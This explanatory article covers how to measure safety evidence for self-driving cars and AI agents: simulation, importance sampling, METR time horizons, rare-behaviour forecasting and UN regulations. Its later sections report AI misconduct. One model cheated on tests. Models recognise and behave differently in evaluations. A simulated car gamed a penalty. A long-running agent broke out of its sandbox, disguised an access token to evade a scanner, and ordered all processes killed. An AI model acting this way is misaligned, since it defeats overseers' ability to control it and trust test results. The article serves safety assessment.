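
A crash record from cars with safety drivers measures how well the software and the driver perform together. Suppose that once every 10,000 miles the software makes an error that would cause a crash, and the driver prevents 99 of every 100 such crashes. Together they crash once per million miles, but the software alone would crash 100 times as often.

The driver's contribution can also change as the software improves. Zhao and colleagues warn that better automation probably makes drivers less able to take over, because they trust the car more and lose track of what is happening around it. If an update halves the software's errors but drivers then prevent only 97 out of 100 crashes instead of 99, the combined crash rate rises by 50% even though the software is safer.

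Supervised miles can still provide evidence about the software if the operator examines what happened at each takeover. It can *replay* the event to estimate what the car would have done:

1. Take the recorded positions and speeds of everything nearby at the moment when the driver took over.
2. Run the same version of the software forward from that moment in a simulator, with models of how the other road users would have reacted.
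3. Record whether the simulated car crashes, and how badly.

Suppose an operator takes 200 takeovers from a million supervised miles and replays them in simulation without the human's intervention. The car clearly crashes in 20 and clearly avoids a crash in 150, while the result in the other 30 depends on how other road users would have behaved. If there were no actual crashes, the estimated rate for the software alone is between 20 and 50 crashes per million miles. The operator should publish the whole range, because simulating more cooperative road users could lower a single estimate to 20.

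Replay cannot recover situations that the software never attempted. If the driver always takes over before a difficult junction, there is no record of how the software would have handled it, so the operator should credit no exposure there. Supervised miles also provide little evidence about tasks that the driver routinely does, such as following a police officer's hand signals or moving a broken-down car out of the road. In a driverless service, the software or remote staff have to do these tasks, so the operator needs to test them separately.

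Tesla's two largest robotaxi areas show why such records are hard to combine. Understanding Robots reports that the company's service in the San Francisco Bay Area stretches from San Jose to Berkeley, with a safety driver in every car. The Texas service includes driverless cars, but they drive on different roads. Neither record can show how well the software would drive on San Francisco's streets without a safety driver. Tesla could learn more by taking the moments when Bay Area safety drivers took over and replaying them with the version of the software that drives unsupervised in Texas.

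## Simulated experience and training compute

Besides replaying takeovers, an operator can simulate whole trips, and the totals can soon exceed what a real fleet could drive. Developers report this simulated experience in three ways: the distance driven in simulated tests, the simulated time used in training, and *compute*, the number of calculations the computers performed.

Gigaflow is a driving program trained entirely in simulation. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) reports that it trained for ten days and covered 1.6 billion simulated km. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports that in a simulated test it drove more than 3 million km between incidents, meaning collisions or departures from the road. The 1.6 billion km were part of its development, so only the 3 million km figure measures performance,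 and it comes from a simulator where the other cars were running the same program.

### Why compute does not measure variety

An operator that replayed one unchanged 30-second scene a million times would add almost a year of simulated driving and use a million times the compute of a single run, but the software would have been tested in only one situation.

The same amount of compute can produce very different amounts of simulated driving. Sisask and colleagues trained two driving programs on the same hardware for about the same time, eight to ten days. One used a simple neural network and trained on 630 years of driving. The other used a Transformer, which needs more calculation for each decision, and trained on 57 years. On one set of test routes, the Transformer completed 84% of a route on average, compared with 56% for the simpler network. The Transformer also ran more red lights, so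 their overall scores were about equal, even though the simpler network had trained on eleven times as much driving.

Both programs trained on a map of one city, Tartu in Estonia, with 436 km of lanes. At an average of 30 km/h, 57 years of driving would cover every kilometre of lane about 34,000 times, with different traffic each time. Each training run lasted 20 to 40 seconds in an area 200 metres square. Pedestrians followed fixed paths, and the software always had the position of everything nearby.

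The programs also learned unwanted behaviour from flaws in the simulator. The simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering a junction and penalised cars for crossing it. The Transformer sometimes avoided the penalty by driving around the line in the oncoming lane. More training on the same map would not have corrected this, because the simulator did not penalise the manoeuvre.

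### What "years" of machine experience contained

OpenAI Five was a team of five programs that played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams try to destroy each other's base. In 2018 OpenAI said the system played 180 years of games against itself every day. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) also gave the figure as 900 years, which counts the same games once for each of the five programs.

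OpenAI said the system had played about 45,000 years of games over ten months by its final matches in 2019, using 800 petaflop/s-days of compute. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations a second for a day. The company said this was eight times the training compute used for the version that lost to professionals in 2018, but the years of play had risen only 4.5 times, from 10,000. The program's size changed during training, so a year of play did not always require the same amount of compute.

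Those years covered a restricted game with 17 of Dota 2's more than 100 characters. OpenAI tried training with up to 25, but the system did not learn the new ones fast enough to play them at a professional level by the finals. OpenAI also dropped one character after a game update changed his abilities significantly. The experience was still useful within the restricted game, where the final version beat the 2018 version 99.9% of the time.

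The AlphaDogfight Trials, run for the US defence research agency DARPA, explored whether AI programs could learn basic fighter manoeuvres (DeMay, White and colleagues, *AlphaDogfight Trials*, 2022). The winning program, Falco, built by the small company Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights in August 2020. According to Aviation Week's article *DARPA*, Falco had the equivalent of 30 years' experience flying the F-16, while the pilot had just over 2,000 hours.

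The basis for the 30-year figure is unclear. The article mentions at least four billion training examples and billions of dogfights. Four billion dogfights in 30 years would average less than a quarter of a second each. If each example was instead one control decision, at Falco's rate of about ten a second, four billion would amount to just under 13 years.

In those years, Falco trained against 102 AI opponents, always one against one and only with guns. It had perfect information about both aircraft, and it scored hits by keeping the opponent inside a narrow cone 3,000 feet long, so it did not have to learn when to fire. The simulation also omitted the safety rule that keeps aircraft 500 feet apart in training flights, and both sides routinely flew closer than that. In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the programme manager credited Falco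 with beating the pilot "in this limited environment". The result is good evidence about gun duels under those rules, but Falco's 30 years of training included no missiles, wingmen or uncertain sensor readings.

### How driving performance scales with data and compute

More data and compute do improve driving software. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained 84 models at Waymo on recordings of human driving. The models learned to predict how vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists would move. Their prediction error, called the *loss*, followed a curve of this form:

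loss = L + a × C^(−b)

Here C is the compute, and L is a floor that more compute does not remove. The best use of ten times as much compute was to make the model about 4.3 times larger and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. The researchers are unsure whether the floor reflects real unpredictability in traffic or limits in their data.

The data came from 447,000 hours of driving, which the team cut into 541 million examples. Each example covers 16 seconds and starts 1.5 seconds after the previous one, so neighbouring examples share about 90% of their content. Together, the examples total 2.4 million hours, over five times the actual driving time. The researchers note that uneventful driving, such as going straight, dominates the data.

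They then tested the models in simulated 30-second scenarios and found that failures also declined as compute increased. A scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The total could therefore fall even if collisions stayed the same, because the cars' progress came closer to the human driver's. They chose interesting and varied scenarios, so the share that failed is not a failure rate for ordinary traffic.

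When the models were trained only on observations of other road users, ten miles of observed driving reduced the loss as much as two or three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's own drivers. This ratio resembles an exchange rate for relevant exposure, but it applies to training. All the observations also came from Waymo cars, so recordings from other sources may reduce the loss less per mile.

Additional data helps less when it repeats existing data. *STELLAR* (2026), a study of models that detect objects around a car, did not find the strong, regular gains from scale that researchers often report for language models. It attributes this partly to redundancy in driving data, even between separate recordings. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites earlier work in which adding rare scenarios helped more than adding randomly chosen ones.

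Distelzweig and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that more experience cannot replace varied experience. They trained driving programs by *self-play*, in which copies of the same program control all the cars, for 100 billion steps of a tenth of a second each, or about 317 years. With a simple reward, the program almost never caused a collision when driving among its own copies. When the other cars followed standard car-following rules, the collision rate was about ten times as high and did not improve steadily with more training. Gigaflow narrowed this gap by training with many different driving styles.

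### Drawing dangerous situations more often

Simulated tests can use their distance more efficiently than real driving can, because the tester decides what happens. *Importance sampling* makes rare, dangerous situations common in the test, then corrects for this with the same kind of weights that the operator applied to the fleet's log:

1. Estimate how often each situation occurs naturally.
2. Draw the dangerous ones much more often in the simulator, and record how often.
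3. Weight each result by its natural frequency divided by its frequency in the test.
4. Add up the weighted failures and divide by the number of simulated trips.

Suppose the fleet's operator believes that a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on one trip in 10,000. It simulates 10,000 trips and includes this situation in half of them.

| | Pedestrian steps out | Ordinary trip |
|---|---|---|
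| Natural share of trips | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| Share of simulated trips | 50% | 50% |
| Weight | 0.0002 | about 2 |
| Simulated trips | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Failures | 100 | 0 |
| Weighted failures | 0.02 | 0 |

The cars failed on 1% of the simulated trips, but the estimated natural rate is 0.02 ÷ 10,000, or 2 failures per million trips. With 100 failures, random variation makes this estimate uncertain by about 20% either way. Without importance sampling, the operator would have to simulate about 50 million trips to see 100 failures.

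The estimate is only as accurate as the natural frequency in the first row. If pedestrians step out on one trip in 2,000, the true failure rate is 10 per million, five times the estimate. More simulations would only narrow the range around the wrong answer, because every weight would still be too small.

The ordinary trips are a less obvious weakness. Suppose the software also fails on 10 in every million of them, for a reason nobody expected. A sample of 5,000 ordinary trips has only about a 5% chance of including such a failure, so the operator would usually still report about 2 failures per million when the true rate is about 12. If one did appear, its large weight would raise the estimate to about 202. The estimates are *unbiased*, meaning correct on average, but most would be much too low. The zero-failure bound for those 5,000 trips is 600 failures per million, so the operator needs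 other evidence that ordinary trips are safe.

### Testing with trained adversaries

A crash in real traffic can depend on the movements of several vehicles over many seconds, so no single variable controls the danger. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a neural network to decide when a surrounding vehicle should do something dangerous, such as cutting in. The rest of the time, the surrounding vehicles behave as they do in recordings of real traffic.

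Dangerous moments are so rare that an ordinary learning method made no progress. The researchers therefore kept only the training data from moments with a realistic chance of a crash and joined those moments together. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps.

Each test then receives a weight, calculated by dividing each manoeuvre's natural probability by its probability in the test and multiplying the results together. If drivers would naturally cut in at some moment with probability 1 in 10,000 and the test raises this to 1 in 10, a cut-in multiplies the weight by 0.001. The method is unbiased only if every situation that could naturally lead to a crash has some chance of appearing in the test.

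The researchers calculated how many tests each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

| Setting | Natural traffic | Trained adversaries | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
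| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

For the track tests, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving system Autoware drove on real roads among virtual vehicles. It could therefore hit them without damage, but the tests could not measure how well its sensors detected real traffic.

The highway simulation provides the best support for the method. Feng and colleagues ran 234 million tests in simulated natural traffic and about 3 million with the adversaries. The raw crash rate was about 20,000 times as high with the adversaries, but after weighting, the rates and types of crash agreed with those in natural traffic. The track results could not be checked this way because nobody could run 25 million track tests. With only 117 or 156 tests, the track trials were also unlikely to reveal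 a kind of failure that the adversaries had not learned to provoke.

Feng and colleagues argue that results in their simulated natural traffic can represent real-world safety because they built that traffic from recorded driving. But they compared two simulations, which shows that the weighting works but not that the frequencies are right. They varied only the roads and the moving vehicles, so their acceleration does not apply to a failure caused by rain on a camera, though they say others could extend the method to weather.

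### Checking the simulator against real runs

The operator has to show that the simulator behaves enough like the real world before an assessor gives credit for simulated distance. The operator can test the simulator's main parts separately by recording real runs and recreating them in the simulator.

Engineers check the *vehicle model* by sending the same steering and braking commands to a real car and a simulated one, then comparing their paths and stopping distances. Sisask and colleagues found that their simulated cars at first took sharp bends at impossible speeds, so they limited the tyres' grip. They also varied the response to steering and acceleration by up to 10%. Without that variation, their programs made no meaningful progress when moved to CARLA, a simulator with more complex vehicle behaviour.

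Even the definition of a failure can differ between simulators. In about 84% of the Transformer's red-light violations in CARLA, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed. The training simulator did not count these cases as violations.

Engineers check the *sensor model* by comparing what the software detects in real and simulated images of the same scene. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) used such pairs to adapt programs trained on simulated images to real camera images. An operator could leave some pairs out of that adaptation and use them to test whether the software misses the same pedestrians in the real and simulated images.

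Such pairs are also needed for worlds generated by video models. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) measures how the loss of these models falls as data, compute and model size increase. This helps developers plan training, but a low average loss does not show that driving software would make the same mistakes in generated footage as on a real road. For example, a model could produce convincing streets but incorrect reflections on wet asphalt.

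For *road-user models*, Distelzweig and colleagues compared simulated vehicles with recordings on a standard realism score, on which the recordings score 0.80. They also tested driving programs among each kind of vehicle in 1,000 difficult scenarios and scored the programs out of 100 for reaching the goal safely and driving well.

| What controls the other vehicles | Realism | Score of self-play program | Score of program trained to imitate people |
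|---|---|---|---|
| The self-play program | 0.64 | 59.5 | 33.3 |
| Car-following rules | 0.67 | 46.7 | 27.7 |
| The imitation program | 0.74 | 48.5 | 36.2 |
| Replayed recordings | 0.80 | 38.8 | 37.7 |

The self-play program leads by 26 points among its own copies but by only one point among the recorded vehicles. A developer could therefore make it look far better by testing it in the least realistic traffic. The recorded vehicles are not fully realistic either, because they cannot brake to avoid a collision as a real driver might.

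Realistic movement does not guarantee realistic outcomes, so the operator also needs matched runs of the whole system. Suppose the fleet's engineers run 200 difficult tests on a track and recreate each one in the simulator. The car fails 20 tests on the track and 20 in the simulator, but only 12 of these are the same tests. The failure rates are identical and the outcomes agree in 92% of tests, yet the simulator fails to reproduce eight of the 20 track failures, or 40%. With so few failures, the true share it reproduces could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If the engineers then adjust the simulator to reproduce those eight, they need new track runs to check it.

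### How much real driving simulation can replace

A successful comparison supports the simulator only in conditions like those of the matched runs. A tyre model that predicts braking well on dry roads at 50 km/h may be wrong on wet roads at 80 km/h. Operators most want simulation for conditions in which they have little real driving, so they also have the least data there to check it against. Outside the tested range, a simulated failure is still worth investigating, but a clean result is weak evidence of safety.

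Zhao and colleagues suggest using simulation as a source of prior confidence, which offers a way to calculate that credit. Suppose the fleet drives 100 million simulated km on wet nights without a failure. If the simulator were perfect, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.03 failures per million km. After checking the simulator, the assessor is 90% confident that the real rate is no higher than this.

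The operator wants to claim with 95% confidence that the fleet fails at most 10 times per million km on wet nights. Without the simulation, this would take about 300,000 km of real wet-night driving without a failure. The conservative Bayesian formula reduces the requirement to about 75,000 km if prior confidence is 90%. The fleet's existing 10,000 km count towards this only if the engineers did not use them to build or check the simulator.

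Another 100 million simulated km would hardly change the requirement, because the remaining doubt is about the simulator. If matched runs in the rain raised the assessor's confidence from 90% to 94%, the requirement would fall to about 19,000 km.

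## Test experience for software agents

A software agent is usually a language model connected to tools that let it run commands, edit files and send messages. Its developer can't measure its experience in kilometres, real or simulated, but can use at least five other units, which suit different kinds of failure.

### Units of exposure for an agent

| Unit | Failures it can help to bound | What the total hides |
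|---|---|---|
| Runs, each covering one task from start to finish | A task that ends badly, such as with a deleted database | A two-minute run counts as much as a two-day run |
| Tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes | Errors that can occur anywhere in the text, such as printing a password | A wordier model gains exposure without doing more work |
| Tool calls | Single harmful actions, such as sending a file to the wrong person | Harm from a series of calls that each look acceptable |
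| Task length, in the time a person would need | Failure to complete work of a given difficulty | How long the agent ran and what it did on the way |
| Hours of unattended work | Failures that develop slowly, such as losing track of an early instruction | Idle time, and large totals made up of short runs |

Suppose a company's coding agent has completed 10,000 runs, averaging half an hour each, without deleting anything it should have kept. The zero-failure bound is 3 failures per 10,000 runs or, because the runs total 5,000 hours, 6 failures per 10,000 hours. For a planned 40-hour run, the per-run bound limits the chance of a failure to 0.03%, while the per-hour bound limits it to 2.4%, which is 80 times as high. Neither limit is valid if the agent tends to go wrong only after ten hours and no recorded run lasted more than two. The company should therefore report how many runs it has of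 each length.

OpenAI measures its use of agents in "agent workdays" of eight hours of continuous running. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that daily use rose from 0.5 to 5.7 agent workdays per researcher. That is about 46 hours of running a day, which is possible only because researchers run several agents at once. Ten agents running for four and a half hours each would produce roughly that total but provide no experience of a 46-hour run.

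### Long tasks in METR's test suite

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs the best-known tests organised by task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's *50% time horizon* as the length of task, in human expert time, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve of this form to the model's results:

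chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer.

The horizon measures task difficulty, and agents usually finish tasks several times faster than people. METR also says that solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task.

METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January. Of these, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, though METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the 228 tasks were designed to last 16 hours or more.

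METR runs each task six times, but the repeats provide less evidence than six different tasks would. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, for example, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. If an assessor counts each task once, and treats the tasks as a random sample of the planned work, an agent that did nothing harmful in the whole suite would have these bounds:

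| Tasks | Number | 95% upper bound on harmful runs |
|---|---|---|
| All lengths | 228 | 1.3% |
| 8 hours or more | 31 | 9% |
| 16 hours or more | 5 | 45% |

The suite also measures ability poorly at that length. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, METR's David Rein calls the measurement "extremely noisy". In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

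How cheating is scored can matter more than the number of tasks. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it exploited bugs or used forbidden shortcuts more often than any public model METR had evaluated on the same agent software. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports a horizon of about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Discarding the runs with cheating left little data on long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

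Human completion time is also an imperfect measure of how difficult a task is for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks using results from 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any more difficult for the AI systems. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A good record on short tasks can lead assessors to overestimate how close a system is to completing long ones.

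A newer suite has begun to fill the gap. METR published its update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new suite adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The count of five long tasks therefore applies to the January suite, not the newer one, but the new results suggest that the January suite's automatically scored tasks also left out work that depends on judgement.

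Results from real work support the same conclusion. A 12-hour horizon implies success on more than half of METR's four-to-eight-hour tasks, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October its agents completed 35% of the research tasks of that length that staff gave them. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code to serve models to users. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* takes such figures as proof that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do in practice. Part of the gap could instead come from staff giving harder tasks to better agents, which OpenAI warns about.

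### Forecasting rare behaviours

A chatbot may answer billions of queries, while its developers test it on thousands. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each test query by measuring how close the model came to misbehaving. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query that it refuses 999 times may get a harmful answer on the next attempt. The researchers call the chance that a single response shows the behaviour the query's *elicitation probability*, p. Their forecast has five steps:

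1. Measure p for each test query. For one exact harmful sentence, the model's own word probabilities give p directly. For harmful content in general, sample 100 or more responses and count.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find S, the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative.
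4. To forecast the worst of n queries in deployment, set S to 1/n. The line then gives ψ = −(ln n + b) ÷ a.
5. Convert back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. This method forecasts how often a behaviour the testers have already defined will occur, whereas the Good–Turing method estimates how often new types of situation will appear.

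Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. On the fitted line, the top 1% of queries have a p of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% have a p of at least one in 10,000. One response to each query would almost certainly reveal nothing. If the same line describes the rest of the tail, the forecast is:

| Queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Chance of at least one harmful response |
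|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | 74% |

In a million queries, at least one harmful response is likely, even though the worst query produces one only 6.5% of the time. For comparison, after 1,000 responses with no harmful ones, the zero-failure bound would still allow up to 3,000 harmful responses in a million.

Jones and colleagues tested the method with up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), compared with about 250 (2.4) for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The new method underestimated the risk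 34% of the time, and the simpler one did so 72% of the time. In absolute terms, the new method's average error was under two percentage points, because many of the probabilities were tiny. The forecasts are useful for deciding which behaviours need more testing, but a safety case could hardly rely on a figure that may be wrong by a factor of 50.

The method assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. The ten highest scores also depend on which queries were in the test, and the test may not include the most extreme kind. For a long-running agent, measuring p would mean repeating a whole run a hundred times or more, which takes a lot of computing time if each run lasts hours.

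### Tests built from real conversations

Taking test queries from actual use can bring the two distributions closer. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They drew random conversations from recent ChatGPT traffic, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the unreleased model write the next response. Automated graders counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the responses. After release, the researchers applied the same graders to real traffic and compared the rates.

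The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed the forecasts it evaluated before looking at the real rates, although the team had updated the method after the release. Across three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The method correctly predicted the direction of large changes in disallowed content in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use conversations that had caused trouble before, did so in 7 of 13.

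A much simpler forecast, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, was more accurate for 9 of the 20 categories, and the new method was no better overall by the team's main measure. The new method was better in 8 of the 11 categories where behaviour had changed substantially, and those changes are the main reason to test a new version.

The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the test software and the live service. They calculate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the two had matched perfectly. The conversations also excluded business accounts,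 Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and anything with a file attached, so the forecasts give little evidence about those uses.

Agents are harder to test this way because their actions depend on files and services that change. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. The researchers instead had a second model imitate the tools' responses, using the original session, a copy of the code from that time and records of past tool calls. A third model then tried to tell simulated sessions from real ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% without those aids. The simulated sessions therefore looked realistic to that model, but a separate comparison is needed to establish whether they provoke the same failures as real ones.

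Simulations are still likely to miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

### When a model recognises a test

Test results support a claim about deployment only if the system would behave the same way in deployment as in the test. A car's brakes work the same on a test track as on a road, but a language model can respond to signs that it is in a test, such as an exam-style question or an oddly tidy set of files. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports that this has already influenced the results of some safety tests.

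Suppose an agent passes 10,000 tests, and 99% of them are recognisable as tests. If the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test, only the other 100 are relevant to ordinary use. The 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate in ordinary use is then about 3%, rather than the 0.03% it would be if all 10,000 were relevant. Another 10,000 tests of the same kind would add only 100 relevant ones.

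Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are by asking GPT-5.2 to classify complete sessions.

| Sessions | Classified as a test |
|---|---|
| Traditional tests, by group | 98.9% to 100% |
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% |
| Tests built from real conversations | 5.1% |

Even if a model can identify a test when asked, it may not consider the possibility while working. However, in tests for scheming, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 27% of sessions, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Tests built from real conversations lack most of the clues that identify a test, which may be a better reason to use them than the forecasts they produce.

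A clean record is also harder to interpret when an agent can recognize tests. The Decoder reports that METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so obviously, because this suggested that more serious problems would also be noticed. METR would worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since it might have learned to evade detection.

### A long-running model in limited use

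OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes failures that the company's tests had missed. Some staff had access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one task, they told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, although the task's instructions were to submit them to a public page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the barrier meant to block outside access, and posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier, so testing them had provided no experience of what an agent might do after an hour of trying.

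In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, a kind of password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while its program ran. A count of harmful tool calls could miss this, because each step can look acceptable on its own.

OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. It then replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones low in severity. One of these was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to stop on the machine, but the command timed out before it ran. An assessor who classified failures by what the agent attempted might have judged it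 more severe.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. It did not say how many runs or hours this covered, so outsiders cannot calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. If staff made 500 long runs, they would have a 92% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 200 runs, but a 5% chance of seeing one that occurs once in 10,000.

The episode supports staged deployment, because a small group found serious faults before the model reached the public. It also had harmful effects outside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but other participants in the public contest had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The leaked method was a faster way to train a small language model, but if a customer's data had leaked, the company could not have recalled that either. An operator planning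 a limited release therefore has to restrict what the agent can reach as well as how many people use it.

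## What certification rules ask for

Regulators must judge a system's record of experience before they allow it into public service. Under the newest rules for driverless cars, the manufacturer proposes how much evidence is enough, and an assessor accepts or rejects the proposal. The American test for small delivery drones instead requires a series of flight hours without a failure.

### Two UN regulations for driverless cars

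On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted two sets of rules for self-driving vehicles. The two sets have largely the same technical requirements but belong to different treaties.

- *UN Regulation No. 185* (R185) comes under a 1958 treaty whose members recognise each other's approvals. It works by *type approval*, in which an authority checks a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it.
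- *Global Technical Regulation No. 26* (GTR 26) comes under a 1998 treaty that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each member is expected to start bringing all or part of such a regulation into its national rules. A member that decides it cannot do so has to give the reason in writing.

Twelve parties, including China, the EU, Japan and the United States, voted for GTR 26 and three abstained, according to the session reports in *ADS* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects documents on vehicle regulation. GTR 26 has been on the 1998 treaty's register since the day of the vote.

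R185 is not yet in force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the new framework to take effect in roughly a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, gives the treaty's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027.

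### The duties on coverage

Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the regulation's main paragraphs. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it benefits from a strict reading, but the quoted duties are clear enough.

| Paragraph of R185 | Duty |
|---|---|
| 7.3.2.14 | The manufacturer describes how it selected scenarios to cover reasonably foreseeable situations, including some in which the system has to start a fallback response |
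| 7.3.2.16(a) | The manufacturer states the methodology, metrics and targets it used to decide that coverage of the ODD and its boundaries is reasonable |
| 8.3.1.4(g) | Assessors check that the tests reasonably cover foreseeable conditions in the intended area, including conditions at and beyond the ODD's boundaries |
| 8.3.2.1.2 | Assessors check that virtual, track and road tests together cover enough to support the safety case |
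| 8.3.2.4.1.5 | Assessors judge whether the tests are suitable, particularly in coverage, consistency and relevance |

Another paragraph requires scenarios of three types. Foretellix cites it as 5.3.2.13, which appears to be its GTR number. *Nominal* situations are ordinary driving. *Critical* situations need prompt action to avoid a crash or make it less severe. In *failure* situations, part of the system has broken down. The manufacturer has to find these scenarios using a mixture of recorded data, expert knowledge and random generation.

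Combining the three types with the hypothetical fleet's four conditions gives twelve boxes instead of four. A million kilometres without a failure would fill the four nominal boxes. The log might contain few critical situations on wet nights, and perhaps no camera failures on wet nights. The operator would probably have to create those situations on a track or in a simulator.

The duty to test beyond the ODD's boundaries also applies to the fleet's snowy mornings. The operator can exclude snow from the ODD, but if snow is foreseeable in the city, the operator still needs evidence of what a car does when snow starts to fall during a trip.

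Annex 7 allows coverage to be measured by both the scenarios included in a test and the abilities the system demonstrates during it. The second measure would reveal cases where a lorry is on the simulated map but never meets the car. The regulation's lists can help a manufacturer decide what to include. Annex 5, for example, describes animal behaviour in as much detail as the behaviour of pedestrians and cyclists. Experts noted this when they discussed whether animals should count as road users, and some asked whether the system would then have to respond to insects.

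### No required mileage and no pass mark

None of these paragraphs sets a number of kilometres or scenarios, or a minimum coverage score. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft GTR did not prescribe a single performance metric. This omission was deliberate. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the working group told the World Forum that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks.

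R185 requires assessors to consider three kinds of test, including road tests, so Foretellix goes too far in claiming that under R185 "miles driven is not evidence". Miles sorted by condition could be good evidence, but a total alone would not satisfy R185 because it does not show which parts of the ODD the miles covered.

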